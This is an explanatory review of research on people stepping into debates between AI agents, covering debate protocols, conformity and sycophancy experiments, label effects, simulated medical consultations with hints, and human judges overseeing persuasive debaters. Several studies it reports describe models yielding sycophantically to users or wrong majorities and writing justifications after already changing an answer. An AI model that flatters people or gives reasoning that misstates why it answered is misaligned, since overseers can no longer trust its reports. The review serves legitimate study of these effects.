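# Human Intervention in Discussions Between AI Agents

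## What does it mean for a person to step into a discussion between AI agents?

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a set number of rounds. A vote or a judge then turns their answers into one result. An agent here is a language model with a role and a memory of the discussion, which reads messages and writes its own. Human intervention is any message, correction, ruling or vote that a person enters before the result is final. The person can change the agents' answer, and the agents can also change the person's judgement. Few experiments have put a person inside such a debate, so much of the evidence about people comes from related settings such as clinics and courts.

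### How a debate runs

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual debate protocol. Each agent first answers the question alone. In each later round, it receives the question and its peers' answers from the previous round, then writes a new answer. After the last round, the software returns the most common answer. In some versions each agent sees all its peers' answers, while in others it sees only a few or a central agent merges the answers each round. A judge can also replace the vote, as in *Meta-Moderator* (2026), where a separate model follows the debate, decides when to stop it and picks the answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) keeps the majority vote but adds a supervising model to break ties.

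A word problem from the prompts of Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, makes a convenient example. One party venue charges a flat $200, and the host must also buy food at $5 a guest. Another charges $25 a guest with food included. At how many guests do the two cost the same? The answer is 10, since 200 + 5 × 10 = 25 × 10. An agent that forgets the food divides 200 by 25 and gets 8. An invented run with three agents might go like this:

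| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Agent B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Agent C | 8 | 10 | 8 |

A starts with the right answer, 10. In the second round, A reads two answers of 8 and switches to 8, while C reads A's working, notices the food and switches to 10. They revise at the same time, so neither sees the other's change. In the third round, C sees that the other two agents both answered 8 and switches back. The vote is unanimous and wrong, although A and C each had the right answer at some point.

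A person could enter before the first round by choosing how to word the question. After the first round, while A's answer is still 10, the person could add a message to the transcript that all three agents read before they revise. The person could do so again after the second round, and this time C has the right answer. After the vote, the person can only accept or reject the 8 on which all three agents agree.

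In practice, people join the discussion where the software pauses for them. Microsoft's *Use group chat orchestration* describes a chat manager that checks before each agent's turn whether to ask for human input. AutoGen, another Microsoft toolkit for teams of agents, can include a stand-in for the user among the agents, and the whole run then halts until the person replies. Its documentation recommends this only for short exchanges, such as clicking a button to approve. For anything slower, the team can end its run, save its state and resume when the feedback arrives. Pace is also a problem for the person. Pilot participants in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) were uncomfortable when agents suddenly posted large amounts of text, much faster than anyone could type a reply.

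### What the person can do

A moderator manages the discussion without supplying the answer. In the party example, the moderator might ask each agent to list every cost at each venue. This adds no facts, but it could well reveal that the food was left out. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) includes a prompt for a model in this role, with instructions to ask the debaters for detail, wait for at least two exchanges, then end the debate and name the winning side. A person could follow the same instructions, though naming the winner goes beyond moderating because it is a ruling.

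Supplying or correcting a fact ("food costs extra at the first venue") leaves the agents to do the calculation, and they may still ignore or misuse the fact. A ruling settles either a narrow question ("count the food") or the whole matter (the answer is 10). A vote adds one to the count without changing the arguments, so it changes the result only when it is pivotal, meaning that the group would have decided differently without it. A human vote for 10 changes nothing against three votes for 8, but it would have forced a tie after the second round.

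Approving a finished result is different from stepping into a discussion. In the human-in-the-loop documentation for Microsoft's Agent Framework, feedback goes back to the agent, which revises its output, while approval lets the output pass to the next step. The text of the EU's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page similarly lists the power to disregard or reverse an output separately from the power to intervene in a system's operation or stop it. (These rules cover high-risk systems, and for those in the Act's Annex III they apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.) A person who rejects a finished answer still has to find another one, whereas a person who intervenes changes what the agents read next, and the effects, including those of the person's mistakes, can spread through the remaining rounds.

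### Why add a person at all

Agents can persuade each other to abandon correct answers. Wynn and colleagues built ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and let each group revise its answers twice. They compared the majority answer before and after the revisions, using 100 questions per test and repeating each test five times. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. It fell in seven groups on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and in four on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents.

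The ten-out-of-ten result is weaker than it sounds, because half of the drops on CommonsenseQA are about two points or less, roughly the size of the standard errors. The switches between rounds are stronger evidence. Among agents that moved between right and wrong answers, more went from right to wrong than the other way, and an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff, but this didn't help, and in many cases right-to-wrong switches increased.

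Those models are small and old, and newer results are milder. A reasoning model in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) changed its answers only 2.2–6.1% of the time, against 42–90% for comparable models without explicit reasoning. In one test, debate reached 90% accuracy where a single agent scored 85%, at nearly fifteen times the cost, though it still replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that debate among three agents beat a plain vote over their first answers by about one percentage point on two models, with an inconclusive gain on a third. But unanimous wrong answers became more common on all three models, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with agents that reconsidered alone. After twelve rounds, three agreeing agents carried about as much weight as one independent voter. Debate's effect on accuracy may therefore matter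 less than its tendency to make errors look well supported, which can mislead a person who steps in only at the end.

Choi and colleagues offer a reason why debate adds so little. In their account, an agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The share of balls in the right colour is the agent's chance of answering correctly. Each peer answer the agent reads adds a ball of the matching colour. Since the peers draw their answers from urns with the same starting mix, the expected share of the right colour stays the same in every round, which makes the process a martingale. Individual agents may still move towards the right answer or away from it. In tests with five Qwen2.5-7B agents, a vote over the first answers averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8%.

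If that picture is roughly right, a person helps by contributing a fact the agents lack or a check they did not run. A person who knows no more than the agents do probably just adds one more opinion.

Having a person in the discussion can serve accountability as well as accuracy, since a vote among models leaves nobody to answer for the decision. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans", and points out that the EU's AI Act does not settle how responsibility divides when people and software decide together. Including a person at least links the result to someone identifiable, but it doesn't ensure that they have checked anything.

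### How the agents influence the person

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A host who books for 8 guests without doing the sum makes an error of commission. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

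Anchoring happens when the first figure, answer or description a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. For example, a host who would have guessed 35 guests might say 50 after an agent guesses 60. Framing is the choice of options, words and issues used to present a question. If the agents compare two venues on price, the host may never think of holding the party at home. Something similar happened in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), where an AI agent talked with pairs of people and contributed substantially more of the new ideas, while the people mostly built on them. In some of the set-ups, the agent also pushed for its preferred stance.

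Conformity means adopting a group's answer because the group holds it. For example, the host might calculate 10, see that three agents answered 8, and vote for 8. An observer could not tell whether conformity or automation bias caused the vote, and the host may not know either. An experimenter can distinguish the two by keeping the advice the same and varying how many agents give it.

A person who studies the agents' reasoning to decide which agent to trust may be reading a justification written after the agent had already changed its answer. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read what their peers wrote and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among the agents that went on to change their answers, between 49% and 65%, depending on the model, already gave the new answer when interrupted.

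### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose the host privately gets 10, reads the debate and then rules for 8. The agents have changed the host's answer, and the ruling has then entrenched their error, but the record shows only three agents in agreement and a human who confirmed them. An experimenter who tracks only the agents' answers will miss their influence on the person, and one who tracks only the person's answers will miss the ruling's effect on the agents. A useful experiment therefore records the person's answer before they read anything and again at the end, along with the agents' answers before and after the person speaks. For numerical answers, researchers often express the agents' influence as the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved from their first answer toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two.

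We also need to record whether each change was helpful, meaning a switch from a wrong answer to the right one, or harmful, meaning the reverse. Between the first and second rounds of the party example, C made a helpful change and A made a harmful one. The number of right answers stayed at one, so accuracy alone would not reveal either change.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, also found that gains and losses cancelled out, this time on a large scale. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 exam questions. Where they disagreed, each agent answered again under separate conditions, including reconsidering alone and reading its peers' full reasoning. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions in both of these conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the peers' reasoning turned 107 group answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right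 to wrong.

The agents that reconsidered alone still changed 37% of their answers on the disputed questions. So when agents shift after a person speaks, some of them would probably have shifted anyway, and only a parallel run with an extra round and no human message would show how many. Hao and colleagues also tried to protect agents from being swayed by their peers, but the measure suppressed both harmful and helpful changes and produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

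## Do the agents change their answers when a person speaks?

In *Tipping the Balance*, a master's thesis, Triem (2024) put human text into debates between AI agents playing appeal judges. The thesis is mainly of historical interest now because its agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is one of the few experiments to compare debates with and without human text. The agents had to decide whether to affirm the lower court's ruling in five real US cases about medical privacy. One case concerned the conviction of a doctor who had filmed patients without their explicit consent.

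In one set of 100 debates, three agents argued for three rounds. In another 100, excerpts from the published court opinions, labeled "Human Judge", replaced the third agent. Half of the excerpts were for affirming the ruling and half were against it. Every agent wrote its first opinion before it saw anyone else's, so it could change its position only in the second and third rounds.

With a human judge in the debate, the two agents changed position in 43 of 400 chances (10.75%). Three agents on their own did so in 23 of 600 (3.8%). Agents changed position nearly three times as often with the human text present, but they still kept their position about nine times in ten.

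The label is only one possible reason for the gap. The excerpts were real judges' reasoning, full of citations, and may have been better argued than what GPT-3.5 wrote. They also introduced more disagreement, because agents on their own often began on the same side, whereas half of the human excerpts argued against affirming, regardless of the agents' views. Triem did not run the same excerpts under the label "AI Judge", which would have separated the effect of the label from that of the excerpts. Agents that changed position often mentioned the human's opinion as a factor, but this is weak evidence that it was one, because an agent can write its justification after its answer has changed.

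Other features of the design limit what we can conclude from the 43 changes. The prompt required agents to add a new point supporting their own perspective at every turn, which probably made them look more stubborn than they otherwise would have. The human text was scripted, so it could not answer objections. Running five cases twenty times each is also much less informative than running a hundred different cases. The cases were contested appeals with no agreed right answer, so we can't tell whether the changes were improvements.

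### Changing only the label

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, kept the message fixed and changed who appeared to have sent it. They tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on nine multiple-choice tasks ranging from comparing line lengths to science exams and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a fresh prompt, along with answers from seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong letter and no reasons. In one version, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant in a study with both AI and human participants, and each answer was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

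The seven participants were scripted, so only the tested model chose its own answers. Conformity here is the share of questions on which the model switched from its own right answer to the group's wrong one. The researchers also ran trials in which one of the seven gave the right answer, and they repeated all the trials with an instruction to reason before answering.

| The other participants | Conformity, answer only | Conformity, with step-by-step reasoning |
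|---|---|---|
| Seven wrong, no labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Seven wrong, labelled AI | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Seven wrong, labelled human | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Six wrong AI, one right AI | 16.9% | 6.7% |
| Six wrong AI, one right human | 20.0% | 6.9% |

Without reasoning, the AI label raised conformity by about four points compared with no label, while the human label made no reliable difference. The models followed a wrong AI majority 5.6 points more often than a wrong human one (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 7.8 points). If agents simply deferred to people, they should have followed the human majority more often.

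Soffer and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people followed a wrong group about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when a single ally gave the right answer. In the adapted version, the models followed a wrong AI majority 17.4% of the time. An AI dissenter barely changed that rate (16.9%), but a human dissenter raised it to 20.0%, even though one fewer participant was giving the wrong answer.

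In the party venue example, suppose an agent working alone correctly finds that the break-even point is 10 guests. It then reads six AI answers of 8 and one human answer of 10. Across a hundred such questions, the agent would give two or three fewer right answers with the human's support than if all seven participants had been AIs giving the wrong answer.

The 2.5-point rise is small and statistically weak. Its confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 4.97, with no correction for the paper's many comparisons. A right answer from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4% on average across three ways of dividing the participants: AI against human, the model's own family against GPT models, and two meaningless groups called Blue and Green. The AI-versus-human split had the smallest rise of the three, so the average should not be used as the effect of a human dissenter.

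Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to the unlabelled group and removed most of the label effects. The difference between AI and human majorities was no longer reliable, and a human dissenter reduced conformity slightly, from 8.1% to 6.9%. A small effect remained for the Blue and Green groups. The harmful result therefore applies mainly to agents that answer without reasoning first, for example when a developer has turned reasoning off to save money. The models tested are also fairly small and old by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters.

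When the dissenter had no label, the effect depended on model size. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed a little less when one participant gave the right answer, while five of the eight smaller ones conformed more. Without reasoning, the smaller models mostly kept following the wrong answer until close to a majority of participants gave the right one. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o. When they controlled what four peers answered, an agent was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one and 61.2% with two. If people's answers count in a similar way, a person who persuades one agent may influence the others far more than a person who keeps repeating the answer alone.

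Soffer and colleagues scored only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so they measured whether a person can help an agent keep a right answer, not whether a person can talk it out of a wrong one. Their human participants also gave only the letter of an answer, in a single exchange, whereas a real person could give a reason, such as that the food costs extra.

### Experts, friends and users

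"Human" is a vague label, and a more specific one can have a much stronger effect. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes/no questions with an added line saying, for instance, that nine domain experts had all answered no. They attributed the same kind of answer to experts, to friends or to other language models, and made it right only half the time. When the nine were wrong, the models followed experts far more often than other language models:

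| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as language models. Since friends are people too, being human seems to have mattered little compared with expertise. Bajaj and Tiganj did not include a group of expert language models, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to human experts.

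They also set one person against one language model. The models rarely changed the answer they had given alone, doing so in 7% to 13% of cases when the person was an expert. Between 81% and 95% of those changes were towards the expert's answer, depending on the type of question. When the person was a friend, most changes were towards the language model's answer.

This fits the rest of the evidence better than it first appears to, because the human participants in Soffer and colleagues' study had no stated expertise and so were closer to the friends than to the experts. In another part of that study, the labels described safety credentials instead. When the wrong majority had a credential and the lone right participant lacked one, conformity rose from 19.6% to 28.6%, even for models that had been told nothing about their own standing. These participants were all supposedly AI systems, so the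 result applies to people only by analogy, but it suggests that impressive labels on the agents could make an unlabelled person easier to ignore.

Reasoning may give less protection against claims of expertise. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models were more likely to follow an endorsed answer, right or wrong, when the endorser's stated expertise was higher. Wrong endorsements from experts also made the models more confident in their errors. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were about as susceptible as the others.

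On the other hand, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's claimed expertise made little difference, but that models agreed with wrong opinions much more when these were phrased as "I believe" rather than "they believe". The results may differ because a model already tends to agree with its own user, so credentials add little, whereas the opinion of someone outside the conversation needs a credential to count. No experiment here tests this explanation directly. If it is right, a person's influence depends on whether the software passes their message to the agents as a user's instruction or as another line in the transcript, and the person may not know which.

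A user talking to a single model can change its answers. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), real people discussed contested motions one to one with a language model. The model's stated position moved by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, generally towards neutral, while the people's opinions barely shifted. No other agents took part who might have reinforced the model's earlier view.

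Recent models respond to pushback so differently that an average is a poor guide to how any one of them will behave. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven frontier models judge short moral stories, then replayed each exchange with and without one line of pushback from a user. When the user stated the opposite verdict with fair confidence, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the replay without that line. When the user expressed mild doubt and offered no verdict, the increase was only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict more in response to mild doubt (21.7 points) than to the stated verdict (13.1 points). The stated verdict had no effect on Claude Opus 5.

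Suggesting an answer ("I think it's 8") and questioning one ("Are you sure?") are different interventions, and a model that keeps its answer after one may change it after the other. Questioning can change answers without adding any information. When Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its previous answers to difficult science questions and asked it to answer again, it changed 8.8% of them. Explicitly asking it to reconsider raised this to 16.7%.

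### Disagreement without a new answer

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, recorded changes in the agents' tone separately from changes of mind. A person reading a transcript may mistake the first for the second. Committees of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, none of which has a correct answer. After every reply, the agent reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering, which survey option it now chose and what its position was. The other agents saw only the reply.

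For the most relevant test, Qian used pairs of agents built on models from different developers. At a chosen point, one agent received a private instruction to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other agent then replied with no special instruction. Qian compared 300 of these cases with the way the same debates had originally continued:

| The agent that read the reply | Original debate | Forced opposition |
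|---|---|---|
| Reported leaning towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Reported strong agreement | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Changed its survey option | 6.4% | 7.7% |

Opposition roughly tripled the disagreement agents expressed but hardly affected their choices. A separate model compared their written positions and detected a changed conclusion in 6.7% of cases, versus 5.0% in the original debates.

In Qian's test, Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier statement, including its reasons, lower after an opposing argument, but it mostly kept its answer. Its average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.54 after the argument, compared with 6.76 after neutral filler of about the same length. Inkling, the other model whose probabilities Qian could read, barely changed on either measure.

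Instructions about tone had a similar effect. Agents strongly agreed with each other in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the committee, when told to look for common ground, but in only 10% to 19% when told to stress-test every position. Yet in the two-member debates, agents switched options in only about 4% to 5% of turns overall. A human moderator who asks for tougher argument may well get it without changing the agents' votes much.

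When an agent reported strong agreement with a peer's pushback, it switched options in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of committee. These percentages come from only 16 to 20 turns in each type, and Qian observed the concessions rather than causing them. Still, an explicit concession is better evidence of a new position than a change in tone.

No person took part in these debates, and agents may treat a human challenger differently. The agents Triem studied did not have to state a definite verdict at every turn, so Triem labelled each contribution with the position it seemed to take. Some of the 43 changes Triem counted could be shifts of emphasis that would not have appeared if the agents had been forced to choose between affirming and not affirming.

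### Why some messages move agents

Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so an agent might have learned to defer to humans in general. However, Soffer and colleagues found more conformity to AI majorities than to human ones. They suggest that training may still explain why a human majority kept most of its influence when other outsiders lost theirs. Conformity was 11.8% for the human group, 6.9% for models from another family and 4.2% for a group given an arbitrary different colour. But the models may also have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human, in which case the human label gave them no new information. The study tested neither explanation. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would test the training explanation more directly.

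Asking a model whom it trusts would be a poor substitute for observing whom it relies on, since earlier work found that models' stated and implicit attitudes can differ. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) therefore measures a model's stated trust separately from which side it relies on after seeing each side's past performance.

An agent may also yield because it is unsure, rather than because the speaker is a person. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes this from the agreeableness that models learn in training, and argues that agents yield more to a speaker who seems expert. The evidence supports uncertainty better than general deference as an explanation. Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, the effect of a confidently stated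 opposite verdict was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own repeated answers were split than on those where it always gave the same verdict. A person will therefore probably have the most influence where the agents are already unsure, and may have very little on questions they get wrong with complete confidence.

The experiments do establish that role labels matter, because researchers have changed the labels while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) extends its authors' urn model of debate to include these labels. In the extended model, an answer marked as a peer's can add more or fewer balls of its colour to the agent's urn than one marked as the agent's own.

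Suppose an agent's urn holds six balls for 10 guests and three for 8. The agent has just answered 10, and its peer has answered 8. If each answer adds one ball, the urn now has seven for 10 and four for 8, so the agent will probably repeat 10. But if the "peer" label makes the other answer worth five balls, the count becomes seven to eight, and the agent is slightly more likely to switch. In general, the chance of following the peer minus the chance of repeating one's own answer is

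(*b*<sub>peer</sub> − *b*<sub>own</sub> + *w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>own</sub>) / *N*

where *b* counts the balls already in the urn for each answer, *w* is the number that each label adds, and *N* is the total afterwards. In the second case this gives (3 − 6 + 5 − 1) / 15, or 1/15.

Removing the "self" and "peer" labels should make an agent give equal weight to its own answer and its peer's, leaving only its existing beliefs to influence its choice. Choi and colleagues tested this in real debates. On the MMLU exam questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw the labels followed its peer more often than it repeated its own answer, with a gap of 0.608 between the two rates. Without the labels, the gap fell to 0.024. They compared only "self" with "peer", so the weight an agent would give a person's message remains unknown. The results on experts and friends suggest that this weight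 varies between people.

Qian proposes a different explanation, that agents keep their answers because they share the same context. Agents that work from the same prompt and much the same knowledge seldom have anything new to tell each other. In one of the rare switches, an agent changed its answer after its peer explained how people ordinarily read the survey question, which its own reasoning had left out. If so, a person would influence the agents most by supplying a fact they lack, as in the urn model. The excerpts from court opinions may have worked this way, since they contained legal arguments that the agents might not have produced themselves.

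Shared context is plausible, but Qian leaves a direct test to future work. For human intervention, such a test would send agents the same message with and without the new fact, labeling each version as human in some runs and AI in others. It would also need several rounds, because agents may respond to a speaker's record as well as to the latest message. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) had scripted peers answer wrongly in earlier rounds and then correctly in the last one. In that round, five older models missed, on average, 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. These experiments don't test whether a person who makes an early mistake would lose influence in the same way.

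## Does a correction in mid-discussion make the result more accurate?

The most direct evidence comes from simulated doctor's appointments. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reported that correct interventions raised diagnostic accuracy by up to 40%, while wrong or biased ones lowered it by up to 6%. They had reported the same figures in a 2025 workshop abstract. However, no person took part in the study, and the paper's own tables contain losses much larger than 6%, so the case for letting people step in is weaker than the gap between the two figures suggests.

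### Hints from an agent that knew the diagnosis

Five agents, all running on GPT-4.1, simulated each appointment. A patient agent described symptoms, a doctor agent asked questions and a third agent supplied test results. After ten turns with the patient, the doctor agent could consult a specialist agent for up to five more turns. The fifth agent wrote the "human" interventions. Its prompt included the correct diagnosis and instructions to make either a right or a wrong suggestion, with or without reasons. For a patient with an epidermoid cyst, it suggested dermatology and, more narrowly, "Cutaneous Cysts".

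That hint nearly gives the answer away. A real doctor who steps in has no answer key, so the study can show the effect of a correct hint but not how often a person's hint would be correct.

To decide when to intervene, Liu and colleagues first ran all 214 cases without hints and had the doctor agent name its best diagnosis after every turn. Software converted each diagnosis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared it with the previous one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical diagnoses and lower for less similar ones. The researchers defined "fault points" as the tenth of turns with the lowest similarity, where the diagnosis had shifted most. Many were in the second or third turn, or at the start of the specialist consultation. In a new run, the researchers inserted the hint at the case's fault point.

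A large shift may be an improvement, since a test result may have just led the doctor agent from a wrong diagnosis to the right one. The agent's answer is easy to change at these moments, for better or worse.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the final diagnosis was right:

| Test | No hint | Right hint | Right hint with reasons | Wrong hint | Wrong hint with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
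| Main comparison | 50 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| 25 cases, hint during the patient interview | 60 | 60 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 25 cases, hints in both interview and consultation | 60 | 76 | 60 | 40 | 36 |
| 21 cases where the diagnosis was furthest from the truth | 19.0 | 33.3 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Hint at the same moment in every case | 25.4 | 28.8 | 30.2 | 26.9 | 29.7 |

Both headline figures are percentage points. The 6% matches a separate test on 50 cases, in which wrong hints imitated nine cognitive biases. An overconfident hint cut accuracy from 50% to 44%, a difference of three patients. Liu and colleagues don't say which comparison produced the 40%, but it is close to the 38-point rise in the fourth row, where accuracy tripled from 19.0% to 57.1%. They also compare 19.0% with 60% in a set of 25 cases with three fault points each. They probably reused the baseline from the smaller set,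 because 19.0% is 4 out of 21 patients but doesn't match any whole number out of 25.

The 40% therefore seems to come from cases with more room for improvement than usual. The doctor agent got 17 of those 21 cases wrong without help, so a hint could do little harm, and even wrong hints raised accuracy. The 10-point gain in the main comparison is a better guide to how much a correct hint helps. The 6% also understates the possible harm, since a wrong hint during the patient interview lowered accuracy by 28 points.

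The last row counts somewhat against the idea that content matters most. When the hint always came between the interview and the consultation, a wrong suggestion with reasons did almost as well as a right one. This might mean any prompt to reconsider helps a little. But the row covers only 1,061 runs, and if they were spread evenly over the five conditions, gaps of under five points could easily be due to chance. Its baseline is also much lower than the one in the main comparison, so comparing the two rows can't show that fault points are better moments to intervene. Testing that would require giving the same hints on the same cases, some at fault points and some at random turns.

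The transcripts suggest that a wrong hint does the most damage when it is plausible. The doctor agent ignored three suggestions of diabetes for a patient with a rectal mass and bleeding. But when it received a hint about abdominal tumours in an infant with a swollen belly, it asked about tumours, overlooked the signs of Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder, and got the diagnosis wrong. Correct hints had a drawback too, because they made the doctor agent more likely to settle on a diagnosis early, sometimes without consulting the specialist. A person who corrects one error may therefore cut short the checks that would have caught another.

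Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* that when agents correct each other, it is hard to block only the harmful revisions because doing so requires already knowing whether the original answer was right. A person deciding whether to intervene has the same problem.

### Catching an error early

In an ordinary debate, an agent posts its whole message before anyone can reply. For example, if the first sentence leaves out the food at a party venue, the other agents read a full calculation built on that mistake. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) tested a format that reveals each message one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the listening agents choose whether to keep listening or interrupt, and rate how urgently they want to speak from 0 to 9. The interrupter with the highest rating speaks next, and the software deletes the rest of the original message.

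Three agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, debated 1,000 exam questions. The researchers fixed the agents' starting answers, so that each format began with the same mixture of right and wrong, and capped the public discussion at 500 tokens, or very roughly 375 words. At the end, the majority answer won:

| Debate format | Right when two agents start wrong | Right when one agent starts wrong |
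|---|---|---|
| Fixed speaking order, whole messages | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| Most urgent speaker next, whole messages | 43.7% | 73.8% |
| Most urgent speaker next, with interruptions | 49.5% | 79.2% |

The fixed-order format was at a disadvantage because a wrong agent always spoke first. The second and third rows make a fairer comparison, and there the interruptible format scored 5 to 6 points higher. When only one agent started wrong, a vote before the debate would always have been right, but debate made about a fifth of those results wrong, even with interruptions. Debate helped in the other column, where an immediate vote would always have been wrong.

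Most interruptions changed nobody's answer. When two agents started wrong, 15.2% of interruptions moved at least one listener from wrong to right, and 7.1% did the reverse. Interruptions by agents with the right answer worked relatively often between about 50 and 200 tokens into the discussion. At around 300 to 350 tokens, interruptions by agents with the wrong answer were more successful.

An early interruption keeps the rest of a faulty argument out of the transcript, so the other agents have less of it to build on. They also have more of the discussion left to use the correction. This plausibly explains the results, but Kimura and colleagues did not test the same correction both early and late. The agents chose when to interrupt, and those that interrupted late may have faced harder questions or more firmly held views.

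No people took part in this experiment. A person could probably keep up with 375 words if the software released the sentences at reading speed. But someone who interrupts after a doubtful first sentence may delete a later sentence in which the agent would have corrected itself.

### A moderator who adds no content

*SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) gives the person a much smaller part. Two agents argue opposite sides of a subject, and a human moderator sets the subject and how combative the agents should be, but contributes no arguments. Chang argues that people often know too little to ask a language model good questions, like a ten-year-old among Nobel laureates, so it is better to let the models question each other.

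In one demonstration, agents debated whether to regulate the use of language models in academic research. They proposed ten topics and narrowed them to five. The moderator set "contentiousness" to 0.9, which produces strong objections and polarising language. After three to five rounds, the moderator asked whether each agent had finished its case, then called for closing statements. Lowering the setting to 0.3 made the agents more willing to accept each other's points. The published algorithm lowers the setting automatically, dividing it by 1.2 after each round, so this step does not strictly need a person.

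A medical demonstration shows why a correction in mid-discussion might help. Given the same list of symptoms, Bard, an early Google chatbot, diagnosed jaundice, and GPT-4 diagnosed hepatitis. After two rounds, Bard conceded that hepatitis was the more specific diagnosis, since jaundice can be a symptom of it. At the lower setting, the two agents then jointly listed further questions and laboratory tests.

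The dataset had 4,921 patient records, but a single worked case can't show how often the debates reached the right diagnosis. For the policy debate, Chang had language models score the arguments, and they preferred the debate to a plain question-and-answer session. Chang did not run the same debates without a moderator, so this comparison doesn't test the moderator's effect. Qian's later experiments give some reason to doubt that effect, since telling agents to be more or less critical changed their tone far more than their choices.

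### Questions from human judges

A person who doesn't know the answer might still help by asking questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two GPT-4-Turbo debaters who had read the story argued over three rounds, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The human judge had not read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. In one version, the judge read the finished transcript and chose an answer. In the other, the judge could comment after each round, for instance to ask for clarification or question one debater, and both debaters saw the comment before continuing.

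Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. When GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions instead, on a larger set of 400, the model judges became less accurate.

Judges' questions may have had little room to improve accuracy. Human judges reached 88% with debate, while people who could read the whole story would be expected to score at least about 89%. Judges most often went wrong because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. A judge who has not read the story would have to guess that a better quotation exists before asking for it.

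An earlier experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), had judges comment in every round and decide when to end the debate. When both debaters were GPT-4, judges were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% when they questioned a single GPT-4 adviser that argued for one answer. Most of the study used human debaters, and with them judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% with a single adviser. But judges commented in every debate, so the study can't show whether their comments helped.

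Questioning can go wrong when the judge ends it too early. In a third of the study's mistaken debate judgements, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching answers, so the debaters had no chance to challenge the judge's final reasoning. The scoring rule encouraged judges to stop early by subtracting a small penalty for each extra round. Anyone paying for agents by the minute has a similar incentive to stop early.

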